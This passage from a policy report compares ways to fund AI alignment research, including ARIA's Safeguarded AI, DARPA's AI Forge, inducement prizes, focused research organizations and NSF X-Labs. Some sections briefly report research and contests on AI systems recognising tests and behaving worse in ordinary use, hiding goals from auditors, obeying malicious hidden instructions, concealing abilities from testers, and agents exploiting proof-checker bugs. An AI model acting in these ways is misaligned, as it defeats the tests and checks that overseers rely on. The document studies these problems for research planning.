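The largest remaining bet is on the tools' mathematical foundations. A model of a power grid mixes computer code, physical forces and chance, which engineers usually describe in different mathematical languages. Ammann and Dalrymple expect category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures relate and combine, to provide a common framework. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this framework with the relational model of 1970, the idea behind most modern databases. If the analogy holds, the framework would be worth far more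 than £59 million. A panel would probably have spread the money across rival approaches, making such a success less likely but limiting the damage if category theory turns out to be the wrong choice.

The pivot also moved the program further from alignment. A gatekeeper would have restricted what a powerful AI system could do, whereas a verified firewall protects a water system from human or AI attackers but doesn't make an AI system pursue what its users intend. Ammann's thesis lists as an open question whether leading models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030," so the program partly depends on alignment research that others must do. Some of the program's work does fit the definition of alignment research. A proof checker lets people accept an AI agent's code without trusting the agent, and part of the tooling money pays for ways to help a small team supervise many fast-working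 agents. But counting the whole £59 million as alignment spending overstates how much Britain spends on alignment.

Dalrymple also hopes that AI companies will train their models on the program's open-source tools. This could make the models write code more honestly, because a proof is harder to fake than a passed test. It would also make the models more capable, at public expense. Dalrymple thinks both sides would benefit, since models that are better at proofs would make the tools more valuable.

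### AI Forge's list of problems

AI Forge began with a sentence in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan called for DARPA to lead a technology program with NSF and the NIST center now called CAISSI in three research areas: interpretability, AI control (keeping AI systems within the limits their operators set) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attack).

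DARPA chose its research challenges through a workshop instead of asking one manager to write a thesis. The workshop, held in January 2026, included eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 military and intelligence agencies. The resulting report, *AI Forge*, was published in June and listed 15 challenges, five in each of three areas, on which DARPA said the participants had reached consensus. DARPA promised to revise the list every six months and has since changed it substantially. *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website, presents the second version. It has nine challenges and adds a fourth area, AI assurance, which covers how to justify continued trust in a system used for a particular mission.

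DARPA argues that AI Forge is needed because companies neglect many national security problems that have no immediate commercial payoff. In DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the program manager, Matthew Marge, adds that companies have the large models and computers, while universities do basic research and train future researchers. Marge thinks some of the most valuable work needs both, so it is hard to do in either place alone. NSF gives a similar reason for taking part, and adds that intelligence agencies can supply uses for the research.

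The companies that helped write the list are also the ones whose neglect of some problems justifies the program. They know best which problems they are not working on, but they could steer public money toward work they would otherwise have paid for themselves. DARPA limits this risk by asking for permissive open-source licenses, which let competitors and the public use the results too.

### How AI Forge chooses a project

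GovSignals' *About AI Forge* describes the procedure:

1. A university joins the AI Forge forum.
2. Riverside Research, the nonprofit that administers the forum, sends its members a call for proposals.
3. The university submits one five-page abstract on one challenge, with a letter of endorsement from its administration.
4. A Governing Council selects some of the teams for a Pitch Day, where they present their projects.
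5. The council picks the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each university.
6. The team works for 12 months, then demonstrates its results to the council.

The lead researcher must spend at least 20% of their time on the project. In the first cycle the budget cap was $1.5 million, including overhead, although DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026) had earlier suggested a range of $750,000 to $3 million or more. The cap was more than twice the average Alignment Project grant, and a team would spend it within a year. The program provides cloud computing on top of this budget, based on applicants' estimates of how much they need.

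Marge's argument for combining universities and companies depends on how much access the companies give to their newest models. If the companies offer only what any paying customer gets, AI Forge would save universities money without letting them see inside those models.

Limiting each university to one abstract makes the council's work easier and gives a small university as many entries as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It also leaves part of the selection to university administrations, which may have to choose between an interpretability group and a cybersecurity group. If the best ten ideas in a cycle came from three universities, the council would see at most three of them, unless the other teams found other universities to lead their bids. The rules let researchers join any number of proposals led elsewhere.

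Only US universities and military academies can lead an AI Forge project, so independent alignment organizations can't, even though some of the field's most experienced researchers work at them. Companies can be subcontractors, but national laboratories can't take part. Lead researchers and co-leads must be US citizens or permanent residents. A foreign researcher on an H-1B work visa can serve as a technical lead after DARPA's checks, which is looser than the limits DARPA suggested in June. Safeguarded AI's cybersecurity call, by contrast, accepts teams from universities, companies and nonprofits.

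The first cycle closed in late summer 2026, on 24 August according to Granted AI, a grant-listing service. DARPA and NSF do not appear to have named any winners by early December, and GovSignals' page for the forum listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The universities may still be negotiating their subcontracts, so this is not yet evidence of failure. DARPA expected to make "several" awards each year. If all 129 institutions entered and ten won, the success rate would be about 8%, close to the Alignment Project's 7%.

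DARPA has used pitch days before. In December 2024, it invited 77 teams to present projects combining AI and biotechnology, funded 42 of them and signed agreements on the same day. Of the winners, 29 had never worked with DARPA, which suggests that the format can attract newcomers quickly. However, more than half of the invited teams won, which seems unlikely at AI Forge unless the council invites few teams to pitch.

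### Does AI Forge still count as the ARPA model?

The two programs give different answers to the five questions about funding mechanisms:

| Question | Safeguarded AI | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the problem? | The Programme Director | Agencies and companies write a list; universities choose from it |
| Who judges success? | The Programme Director, with proof checkers and a red team for the cybersecurity work | The Governing Council, at a final demonstration |
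| When does payment come? | During the work, which can run until late 2027 | During a 12-month award |
| Who bears the cost of failure? | ARIA, though applicants lost time when it canceled a call | The government, though universities pay for their own trips to Pitch Day |
| How fast can the work change course? | Whenever the director and ARIA's leaders agree | Every six months for new projects; running projects mostly finish |

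AI Forge has a program manager, competing teams and specific challenges, as ARPA programs do, but the manager shares the choice of teams with the council. GovSignals lists 13 government sponsors, including the Army, Navy and Cyber Command, but does not name the council's members. If most of them come from the sponsoring agencies, the program resembles a grant competition in which the customers help select the winners.

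The difference matters most for unusual ideas. Suppose one expert in five thinks a proposal is worth funding. If an agency picks one expert at random as its manager, the proposal has a 20% chance. If it appoints a council of five and requires a majority, the chance falls to about 6%. A proposal that four experts in five favor has an 80% chance with a single manager and a 94% chance with a council. A council therefore suits problems on which experts broadly agree, such as protecting AI systems from known kinds of attack. It is a poor way to find a neglected approach to a preparadigmatic problem, unless Marge has more influence over its choices than the published rules suggest.

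AI Forge's short awards partly replace a manager's power to end projects. A team that disappoints gets no further money, so nobody has to cancel a contract. This is easier for officials than what ARIA did, but slower. If the first winners start in January 2027, they will demonstrate their results in January 2028, two years after the workshop that chose their problems. Revising the list of problems every six months helps new applicants but not projects already under way.

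A year is also short for university research. A professor who wins in January could take months to hire a postdoc, so awards will mostly go to groups that already have the right people. Twelve months is enough for some of the work, such as testing whether a control method withstands an attack, but probably not for developing a new theory of interpretability. A team that must give a demonstration within a year has reason not to propose one.

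### What a national-security purpose changes

Much of the AI Forge list would be familiar to alignment researchers, including AI agents whose learned goals differ from their operators' and models that behave differently when they recognize a test. The research is unclassified and its results should be open, so civilian developers could use them too.

DARPA's purpose influences which answers count as useful. It wants methods that work quickly and don't interfere with a mission. Its report also treats the operator's intent as the standard of good behavior, which leaves little room for studying when an AI system should refuse an order. One challenge in the first list asked researchers to secure continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new data after release. DARPA took the position that the benefits outweigh the risks. A researcher who wanted to use the challenge to test whether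 such models are too dangerous to deploy would have had to argue against its premise.

AI Forge has potential customers that most alignment programs lack. If military buyers required a new safety method in their contracts, AI companies would have a reason to adopt it, and they might then include it in the models they sell to everyone else. DARPA says it hopes to make the program's research problems attractive enough for companies to invest in them. Whether companies do so depends on what the sponsoring agencies require, and those agencies have not committed to buying anything.

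## Inducement prizes and challenge competitions

AI Forge's council picks its teams from five-page abstracts and a pitch. A prize is open to anyone eligible, so its sponsor doesn't have to judge whom to back, which grant panels and ARPA agencies find hard. But the wording of the goal matters much more for a prize, and the sponsor usually has to settle it before seeing what entrants will do.

### Targets, tournaments and staged challenges

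Some prizes have a fixed target, and the sponsor keeps its money if nobody reaches it. Netflix paid $1 million in 2009 to a team that made its film recommendations 10% more accurate. The $10 million Ansari X Prize went to the first private team to send a spacecraft capable of carrying three people to an altitude of 100 kilometers twice within two weeks. Setting the target is difficult, because the sponsor may pay for something that was about to happen anyway if it is too easy, and nobody will compete if it is too hard.

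A ranked tournament pays the best entry, regardless of its quality. This suits a sponsor that does not know what is achievable, but the sponsor may have to reward poor work.

In a staged challenge, the sponsor chooses finalists from an early round, pays them to keep working, and awards the main prizes at the end. This lets teams without savings stay in, but the sponsor has to judge which unfinished projects look promising, as a grant funder does.

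### When a prize beats a grant or a contract

Economists usually start from Wright's *The Economics of Invention Incentives* (1983), which compares patents, prizes and research contracts. In that comparison, the best choice depends on what the government and researchers each know. According to the summary in Williams's *Innovation inducement prizes*, a government that knows the costs and benefits of each project as well as researchers do should use prizes or contracts, because it can pay for them from general taxation, whereas a patent raises the price of one product for the people who need it. If researchers know more than the government, and the government must fix its terms first, patents may be better, because companies will avoid projects they privately expect to be worth little.

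Patents are little help with most alignment research, which produces knowledge more often than products. Maurer and Scotchmer point out in *Procuring Knowledge* (2003) that even if someone could patent the fact that DNA is a double helix, it would be hard to collect a royalty every time somebody used it. It would also be hard to collect royalties on an explanation of why a model deceives people.

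The choice for alignment is therefore mostly between prizes, grants and contracts, and it depends on how much the sponsor knows about what it wants. *Prizes or Patents for Technology Procurement* (Brennan, Macauley and Whitefoot, 2011) concludes that prizes are likely to work best when a buyer can specify its need but does not know which technology will meet it. If the buyer knows both, it can hire someone to do the work. It can't write the rules of a prize without being able to state the need. Maurer and Scotchmer call an idea scarce when nobody had identified the need until one person thought of the idea. A sponsor can reward scarce ideas only after it has seen them, as the Nobel committees do. Sponsors of research on how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors are largely in this position.

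Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, add that prizes work well when the sponsor defines the value of the result, as an army does when it buys weapons. They also point out that ordinary grants contain an implicit prize, the chance of future funding. NIH pays in advance and doesn't ask for its money back if a project fails, but researchers who deliver little have trouble winning the next grant. This incentive is weaker in alignment than in biology because a fund that may not run a second round can't promise another grant.

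Theory doesn't favor pure prizes even when the goal is clear. In Gallini and Scotchmer's account, a sponsor choosing among firms of unknown efficiency does best with a mixture of fixed payments and prizes. For ideas that someone must then put into practice, Che, Iossa and Rey find in *Prizes versus Contracts as Incentives for Innovation* that the best design favors the innovator for the follow-on contract when the idea is valuable enough, and adds cash as a further incentive. For alignment, this would mean a prize whose winner also gets a grant to develop the method.

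### Who will enter

A competitor should spend an amount c on an entry only if

p × V > c,

where V is the prize and p is the competitor's chance of winning it. If a $1 million prize attracts 50 equally good entrants and one of them is sure to win, each has a 2% chance, and entering is worth $20,000. That buys a month or two of one researcher's time. A team of three that needed $600,000 for a year of work would have to put its chance of winning above 60%.

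Entering is worth less if everyone might fail to solve the problem. If each of the 50 entrants has an independent 2% chance of solving it, and solvers are equally likely to win the prize, the probability that anyone succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Each entrant then has about a 1.3% chance of winning, so entering is worth about $12,700. The same reasoning applies to drug development. Maurer and Scotchmer cite the industry's estimate that fewer than one in five attempts to develop a drug succeeds, so a reward paid only for successes has to be at least five times the average cost of an attempt.

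Prizes can also attract too many entrants. In the last example, a 51st entrant can expect to collect about $12,600, partly by reducing everyone else's chances. But that entrant adds value to society only if the other 50 fail, so the extra effort is worth about 0.7% of the value of a solution. If a solution is worth $1 million, that is $7,300, and some people will enter who should have done something else. If a solution is worth $10 million, the extra entrant adds $73,000 but can expect only $12,600, so too few people enter. Important alignment problems are probably in this second group, so a sponsor should worry more about serious teams staying away than about duplicated effort.

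Staging helps with that. A sponsor with $1 million could pay $50,000 to each of the ten best short proposals and keep $500,000 for the eventual winner. Each of 50 entrants still has an expected gain of $20,000, but the first round might take only a week's work. A finalist then has $50,000 and a one-in-ten chance of winning $500,000, which is enough to justify spending $100,000. That is five times what an entrant in the open contest could justify. Half of the budget goes to finalists whether or not they succeed.

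### A century of farm machinery

From 1839 to 1939, the Royal Agricultural Society of England awarded prizes for farm machines at its annual show, generally announcing the prizes a year ahead. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) matched the 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from this period with British patents. About a fifth of the entered inventions had patents, and patenting by entrants peaked in the year of the show.

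From 1856 to 1872, the society rotated its prizes through three groups of machines on a schedule set in 1855, so the timing of the prizes did not depend on where inventors were already busy. The effects on entries and patents were even larger in those years, which makes it more likely that the prizes caused them.

Medals drew more entries than cash did, and the gold medal, which the society announced 16 times and awarded 13 times, had the largest effect. The cash covered on average only about a third of the price of one winning machine, while the society's approval was powerful advertising. Alignment researchers don't have machines to sell, but winning a prize could still help employers and grantmakers notice an unknown person with no academic record.

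It is less clear how much of the inventing was new. The 2011 working paper found that inventors switching from other work could not explain the increase in innovation, but the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), reported that switching explained part of it. In a field as small as alignment, a contest that only moved experienced people between alignment problems could easily do harm, but one that moved people from AI capabilities research to safety research would be useful even if the total amount of research stayed the same.

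*Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850, found that inventors of commercially valuable items typically patented them and ignored the prizes. Prizes may therefore attract weaker inventions. This matters less for research that doesn't lead to a product for sale, which is also where the case for public money is strongest.

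### Thousands of software contests

The best evidence on contest size comes from TopCoder, a platform where elite programmers compete to write algorithms. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) used 9,661 contests on 645 problems between 2001 and 2007. The platform split competitors into separate rooms working on the same problem, nearly always with 15 to 20 people in each. Room sizes varied largely because some people signed up and didn't appear, so the researchers could compare larger and smaller rooms on the same problem while adjusting for the competitors' past ratings.

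Each extra competitor lowered the average score in a room by about five points, from an average of 283. People seem to try less hard when they are less likely to win. But a sponsor cares about the best entry, and each extra competitor is another chance of an exceptional one. The study measured a problem's uncertainty by the number of areas of knowledge it combined. The loss of effort was the larger effect for problems that belonged to one area and had a standard method. Adding competitors raised the winning score for problems that combined several areas, which made it hard to predict which approach would work.

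This may not apply to large alignment contests, even though nobody knows which approaches to alignment will work. In a TopCoder problem, only the solution is uncertain. An automated system tests each program, so everyone accepts the winner. In the ill-posed parts of alignment, people also disagree about which entry is best, and 500 entries could just mean more disagreement. The rooms also varied too little in size to show what would happen with hundreds of rivals.

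Money seemed to matter little on TopCoder too. Only about a third of the contests had cash prizes, and the company's executives told the researchers that performance was much the same without them. Pride can be enough to motivate people in a contest that lasts hours, but not through a year of research.

### Large prizes in practice

The Progressive Insurance Automotive X Prize offered $10 million for production-ready cars that could travel at least 100 miles on the energy in a gallon of gasoline. It drew 111 teams, including one from a high school, and three of them shared the prize, according to the White House (2010). In *Grand Innovation Prizes*, Murray, Stern and colleagues (2012) studied the competition through interviews, surveys and direct observation.

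The teams collectively spent far more than $10 million, and three of them each spent more than they could have won. By the entry condition, they were making a mistake, but many told the researchers that winning wasn't a significant reason for entering and that they wanted publicity, new markets or fun. Murray told MIT News in *Using prizes to spur innovation* (2012) that economists tend to see a hundred teams doing similar work as waste. However, a sponsor that doesn't know what the answer looks like may welcome the variety.

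Murray and colleagues also found that theory had neglected the work of running a prize. The organizers had planned a single race with one class of competitors but ended up with two divisions and two more races. Changing the rules midway risks being unfair to teams that have already spent money, but refusing to change them may mean rewarding the wrong thing. Testing is also expensive. The Royal Agricultural Society's trials cost about £2,000 a year by 1878, which was a major reason it later cut back the competitions.

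The car prize is a single case without a comparison group, so it can't show whether such cars would have appeared anyway. Williams called the evidence base for prize policy very small and suggested that federal agencies run field experiments. Challenge Works (2026), which runs prizes and has an interest in promoting them, concedes that systematic evidence on their causal effect is still emerging.

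### The American prize law

US agencies have had broad authority to run prizes since January 2011, when the America COMPETES Reauthorization Act became law. *Prize competitions*, a section of the U.S. Code, allows an agency to reward solutions to a well-defined problem, promote ideas that might otherwise be overlooked, or help contestants develop new skills. Outside donors can contribute, and private organizations can run the contest.

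An agency can't announce a prize until all the prize money has been appropriated or committed in writing. Unspent prize money doesn't expire, so a prize can stay open for years. Awards above $1 million need the agency head's approval, and prizes above $50 million need 30 days' notice to Congress. Judges can't work for an entrant or have a financial interest in one, which is hard to ensure in a field as small as alignment research.

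The law also allows only US citizens, permanent residents and organizations based in the United States to win cash, which would exclude most British alignment researchers. The government can't acquire rights in an entrant's work without written consent, so an agency that wants winning methods to be open to every AI company should get entrants' agreement at the start.

Federal prizes for AI and cybersecurity grew from 17 competitions worth $5.8 million in 2020 to 27 worth more than $36 million in 2024, according to CSET's *How Prize Competitions Enable AI Innovation*. The Congressional Research Service reports that experts see such prizes as supplementing grants and contracts rather than replacing them.

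### Contests for alignment ideas

Nonprofits offered the first alignment prizes. During the contests of 2022 and 2023, models could do little research themselves, so nearly all the ideas had to come from people.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on theory, offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for strategies to elicit latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows. ARC judged each strategy by whether its researchers could describe a situation in which it would fail. For example, a strategy might produce a model that reports what a human observer would believe instead of what is true. This gave ARC a usable standard for an ill-posed problem, but the standard depended on ARC's ability to find flaws.

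ARC received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes and gave 24 honorable mentions, for a total of $274,000. In its report, ARC grouped the ideas into a few families and explained how each could fail. Nobody solved the problem. The payments averaged about $1,400 per proposal, so ARC could expect roughly a few days' work from each entrant. ARC got a broad survey of ideas for less than the average Alignment Project grant, but that sum could not have paid for the years of research that the problem seems to need.

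The AI Alignment Awards, announced in late 2022, offered prizes of up to $100,000 for ideas on how to stop a model from learning the wrong goal and how to make an agent that lets people shut it down. They received 118 entries. One of the winners, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, proposed training agents to have no preference between being shut down early or late. Thornley and colleagues later tested a version of the idea on simple simulated agents. The contest helped start this line of research, which continued with other funding.

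The Inverse Scaling Prize of 2022 had the measurable goal of finding tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Such tasks could reveal behavior that gets worse as AI improves. Judges also weighed how important each task was. The organizers offered a grand prize of $100,000 and several prizes of $20,000 but awarded none of them. Eleven entries won third prizes of $5,000 each. Within months, a Google team led by Jason Wei tested larger models on the 11 winning tasks and found that performance still fell with size on only four. On six others, it fell and then recovered. The entrants had met the goal honestly, but their findings were partly specific to the models of 2022.

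SafeBench, a contest run by the Center for AI Safety from March 2024 to February 2025, offered $250,000 in prizes for new tests of AI safety. Three winners received $50,000 each and five received $20,000 each. The winning entries included a test of whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the data they read, and a test of how much a model knows about its own situation. Both are useful, but their developers published them within months of the contest's opening, so they had probably started work before the contest and might have finished without it.

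Recent contests have mostly asked people to break models. In spring 2025, UK AISI helped sponsor a competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which participants tried to make 22 AI agents violate their instructions. They submitted 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 60,000 worked. That August, OpenAI offered $500,000 in prizes for finding new flaws in its open model gpt-oss-20b, including deception and hiding abilities from testers. Attack contests suit the prize format because a working attack is itself proof of a flaw. However, they show where a model fails, not why it fails or how to prevent it.

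Contests for tests and attacks have produced work that other researchers could use immediately, while contests for solutions have produced promising sketches. The prizes were small relative to the entry condition, so they provide little evidence about what a $20 million alignment prize would do.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge ran from 2023 to August 2025 and asked teams to build AI systems that find and repair security flaws in software without human help. DARPA gave seven small companies $1 million each to compete. About 40 teams competed in the 2024 semifinal, and the seven finalists received $2 million each. The top three teams in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million.

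The semifinal and final together paid $22.5 million, an average of more than $500,000 per semifinal team. Under the entry condition, a team with average prospects could justify hiring several engineers for a year.

DARPA could score the contest automatically because it had planted the flaws itself. To prove it had found a flaw, a system had to produce an input that triggered it. A repair counted only if that input no longer triggered the flaw and the program still worked correctly. In the final, the systems found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted. The finalists agreed to release their systems as open-source software.

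The real flaws matter most here because they suggest that the teams' tools could find more than the flaws DARPA had planted. But it is unclear from the results how much the challenge sped up the technology, since Google and others were developing similar tools at the same time.

### Can anyone write a goal that entrants can't game?

The usual objection to alignment prizes is that entrants will meet the stated goal but miss its purpose. Recent work at Anthropic shows how this could happen without any cheating. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models in several ways and then tested how they behaved in fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the score, but separate audits of the models' behavior showed no improvement. Training a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior on the test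 to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from being in the dilemma.

A prize for the best score on that test could have gone to either method. Training on similar cases is the obvious approach, and it would not have broken any rule. A model that recognizes when it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, might also win while behaving worse in ordinary use.

Adding entrants makes it more likely that a loophole wins. Boudreau and colleagues found that large contests benefit from having more chances of an exceptional result, but an exceptional score can come from a loophole as well as a good idea. If each of 50 entrants independently has a 2% chance of finding a loophole, the chance that at least one does is 64%, and a ranked tournament would put that entry at the top.

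The Anthropic result also suggests a remedy, which is to pay for performance on audits that entrants haven't seen and that differ in kind from the published test. A sponsor could use the public test to choose finalists and have a separate group audit their models before paying. Sponsors would need to replace the audits regularly, because entrants would learn something from every result about what the auditors look for. The audits could also miss problems the auditors hadn't thought of.

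Sponsors can also hold back part of the prize until other people use the result. In 1992, a group of American electric utilities offered $30 million for an efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on the technical specifications, but most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 refrigerators by 1997. Sales fell short and Whirlpool never received that money, according to Williams. An alignment sponsor could pay half when a method passes its tests and the rest a year later if outside groups find that it works on newer models. That would have been a sensible condition for the Inverse Scaling Prize, but the delay would make the prize worth less to entrants who can't wait.

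An alignment version of the AI Cyber Challenge would reward tools that find faults deliberately hidden in models. Anthropic has tried this on a small scale. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could use the model but not inspect its internals or training data, failed. A government could repeat the exercise with many models and automatic scoring if it gave every entrant full access to the models.

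Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, or may simply be different. In DARPA's contest, the real flaws provided a check on this, because anyone could confirm them once a system had found them. Nobody yet has an equally reliable way to confirm that a model has a hidden goal its developers did not put there.

### When AI systems can enter

Prizes for well-posed problems looked different after 6 October 2026, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems, and that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or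 made progress on about 9% of them.

AI systems change the entry condition by greatly reducing c, the cost of an attempt. A mathematician who would spend $50,000 of working time on a problem, with a 5% chance of solving it, needs a prize of at least $1 million. If an AI system has the same chance and an attempt costs $100 in computing (an invented figure), a $2,000 prize is enough. A government that could state 500 alignment questions as exact mathematical conjectures might offer $2,000 for each and owe at most $1 million.

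Such prizes could still be poor value. If every entrant uses the same few models, 50 entries are closer to one independent attempt than to 50, and the sponsor loses the variety that makes large contests worthwhile. The winner would usually be whoever had the strongest model, which at present is a company that hasn't released it. A government with access to that model could run the model on the questions itself instead of offering a prize. At $100 an attempt, trying 4,000 problems once each would cost $400,000, less than the average Alignment Project grant. A prize still makes sense if companies won't give officials access to their best models, or if people and AI systems working together do better than either alone.

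Judging could become the largest expense. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. That leaves about 400 manuscripts for people to check. A prize office could accept only machine-checkable proofs. It could also copy the Royal Agricultural Society, which charged non-members an entry fee and refunded it if the invention was new, even if it didn't work.

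People still have to pose the questions, and this has become a larger share of the work because no proof checker can determine whether a theorem captures what people mean by an honest model. AI helps here by exposing badly posed questions sooner. If a model proves a conjecture about honesty in an hour using a trivial case, the conjecture was probably badly worded, like a specification for a sorting program that can be satisfied by always returning an empty list. The person who posed it can revise it that afternoon instead of discovering the problem after a three-year grant.

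Governments could offer prizes for good research questions. American prize law allows contests that promote ideas, and SafeBench and the Inverse Scaling Prize both paid people for writing tests, which is close to posing problems. But a good question is a scarce idea in Maurer and Scotchmer's sense, so no sponsor can specify in advance exactly what would win. Judges would have to recognize good questions on their own or wait to see which ones other researchers took up. If they waited, the money would arrive too late to support people while they developed their questions.

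## Focused research organizations and NSF X-Labs

A prize pays too late for a team that has to hire engineers before it can show any results. The funder of a focused research organization (FRO) pays a full-time team from the start to build one particular thing. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) published an early proposal for the US government to set up 16 FROs for about $1 billion. Correa (2026) recalls in *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* that federal agencies weren't ready to try the idea, so philanthropists paid for the first FROs.

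### What counts as an FRO

Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, a nonprofit that launches FROs, in 2021. Their 2022 paper with colleagues, *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, described an FRO as a nonprofit startup with $20–100 million, about five years and milestones set in advance, such as improving a measuring system's resolution tenfold. Marblestone and Gamick's later *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* narrowed the budget to $20–50 million and gave ranges of 10 to 30 full-time staff and three to seven years. At the midpoints of those ranges, an FRO with 20 people and $35 million for five years would cost $350,000 per person per year, including equipment. The average Alignment Project grant would pay for less than two person-years at that rate.

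A university laboratory rewards individual scientists for papers and relies on trainees who also need papers. Convergent Research's *Get involved* gives two common signs that a project needs an FRO: it has to hire many engineers at industry wages, or it involves a lot of unpublishable work. A startup can hire the engineers, but its investors want something to sell, which is a poor fit for a tool that researchers should get for free. An ARPA program manager coordinates teams that work on separate parts of a problem from their own universities and companies, whereas an FRO puts everyone in one new organization under a chief executive. A permanent institute is organized around a subject instead of a product and has no planned end. Convergent turns away proposals to hire 20 excellent researchers and let them pursue their own projects in one building.

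An idea is therefore "FRO-shaped" if it passes five tests:

- The founders can say what they will build and who will use it.
- The work needs roughly 10 to 30 people on the same system.
- They can finish in about five years.
- The work would earn them little academic credit.
- No company could soon make money from it.

Most research fails at least one of these tests, and Convergent thinks it should happen outside focused research organizations. Convergent advises founders against attacking the biggest problem in a field directly, because unglamorous tools often contribute more to progress. Marblestone and Gamick guess that all of science currently has only 100 to 200 gaps suited to a focused research organization.

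Convergent looks for gaps by talking to scientists and inviting short proposals. It doesn't fund FROs itself, so it finds an interested donor before helping the founders write a long proposal with milestones, which outside experts review. Donors can therefore veto a project early on. Sam Rodriques, who co-proposed the FRO model with Marblestone, argues in FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs* that federal agencies could replace this matchmaking with open calls, so founders would know in advance that money was available.

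### What FROs have delivered

Convergent had launched ten FROs by December 2025. They have released what Marblestone calls the largest map of which drugs act on which targets in the body, and a global atlas of how efficiently adding alkaline material to the ocean removes carbon dioxide. One of the FROs, E11 Bio, aims to cut the cost of mapping the brain's wiring a hundredfold. Convergent has raised almost $400 million, an average of at most about $40 million per FRO.

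The most quoted result comes from the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, an FRO that works on proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins. Correa reports that FROs have cut the cost of proteomics 27-fold. Marblestone and Gamick describe the institute's result as a nearly 30-fold increase in the number of samples researchers can analyze in parallel. The two figures are equivalent only if machine time is the whole cost, but preparing the samples also adds to it.

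Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who founded or championed FROs. Only a few FROs have finished and become new nonprofits, and no study appears to have compared FROs with similar projects in universities or companies. Rodriques himself calls the model "still an experiment." Convergent could learn more by tracking what happened to the proposals that its experts liked but no donor funded. Those proposals may have been weaker than the funded ones, but tracking them would still show how often the work gets done without an FRO.

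### The Lean FRO

The Lean FRO, the FRO most directly relevant to alignment, develops Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, including proofs about software. Leonardo de Moura created Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013 and founded the Lean FRO with Sebastian Ullrich in July 2023, according to Lean FRO's *About*. Lean FRO's *Mission* (2023) sets a goal of making Lean self-sustaining within five years.

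Sloan Foundation's *Convergent Research* (2023) describes a grant of just under $2 million and explains that Lean needed better automation and usability, work poorly suited to universities' structures and incentives. The financier Alex Gerko later gave $10 million, split equally between the Lean FRO and Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*. In July 2026, Amazon made the largest donation the Lean FRO had ever received, so these three gifts total more than $12 million. Breitner, who works at the FRO, listed a team of 22 in 2025.

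The team released a stable version of Lean 4 in 2023 and has since added a new compiler and a tool that fills in routine proof steps. Amazon has used Lean to verify Cedar, its language for access rules, and Microsoft has used it to verify cryptographic code in its products. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a Lean version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

It is hard to say how much of this the FRO caused. Lean was ten years old when the FRO began, and volunteers finished moving Mathlib to the new version the same month. A paid team plausibly kept Lean usable as demand from AI companies grew, but those companies needed a proof checker and might have paid for the work themselves. Lean would also fare differently today on the test about near-term markets. Few investors cared about proof checkers in 2023, but in June 2026 a startup based on Lean announced $27 million from a venture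 capital firm. The best thing the FRO's record shows is that an FRO that starts before the market does can set an open standard that later companies build on.

Lean FRO's most important work for alignment may be on its proof checker. If AI agents write most proofs, people need to know that an agent can't exploit a bug to get a false proof accepted. Lean FRO plans to make it routine for users to recheck proofs with several independently written checkers, and it is working with AI research teams that have access to next-generation models to make its own checker harder to exploit. In its Hex project, people write specifications while AI agents write both the code and the proofs. This is close to what Safeguarded AI hopes to make common, though people still have to get the specification right.

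### How NSF X-Labs works

NSF (2025) announced a federal program for independent research teams under the name Tech Labs. In May 2026 NSF relaunched it as X-Labs, with $1.5 billion over a decade. Zhang (2025), in *NSF to Issue Large, 'Flexible' Grants to Nontraditional Teams*, reported that NSF would choose two to four teams per topic for a first phase and carry on with one or two. The process has four steps:

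1. A team sends an eight-page proposal on one of NSF's topics. NSF invites the best teams to present their plans to experts.
2. In Phase 0, which lasts 9 to 12 months, NSF pays each chosen team up to $1.5 million to refine its plan and set up an independent organization.
3. The teams that NSF keeps enter Phase 1, which lasts 24 to 36 months and pays up to $50 million a year.
4. Teams that do well can win a Phase 2 of variable length. By its end they should have finished or found other support.

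If NSF keeps to one or two teams per topic, its five topics so far will produce five to ten labs. Ten labs funded at the cap for three years would use all $1.5 billion in Phase 1. NSF will therefore have to fund fewer labs, pay them less or find more money, especially if it adds topics. A lab at the cap would spend as much in one year as Convergent allows its largest FROs in total.

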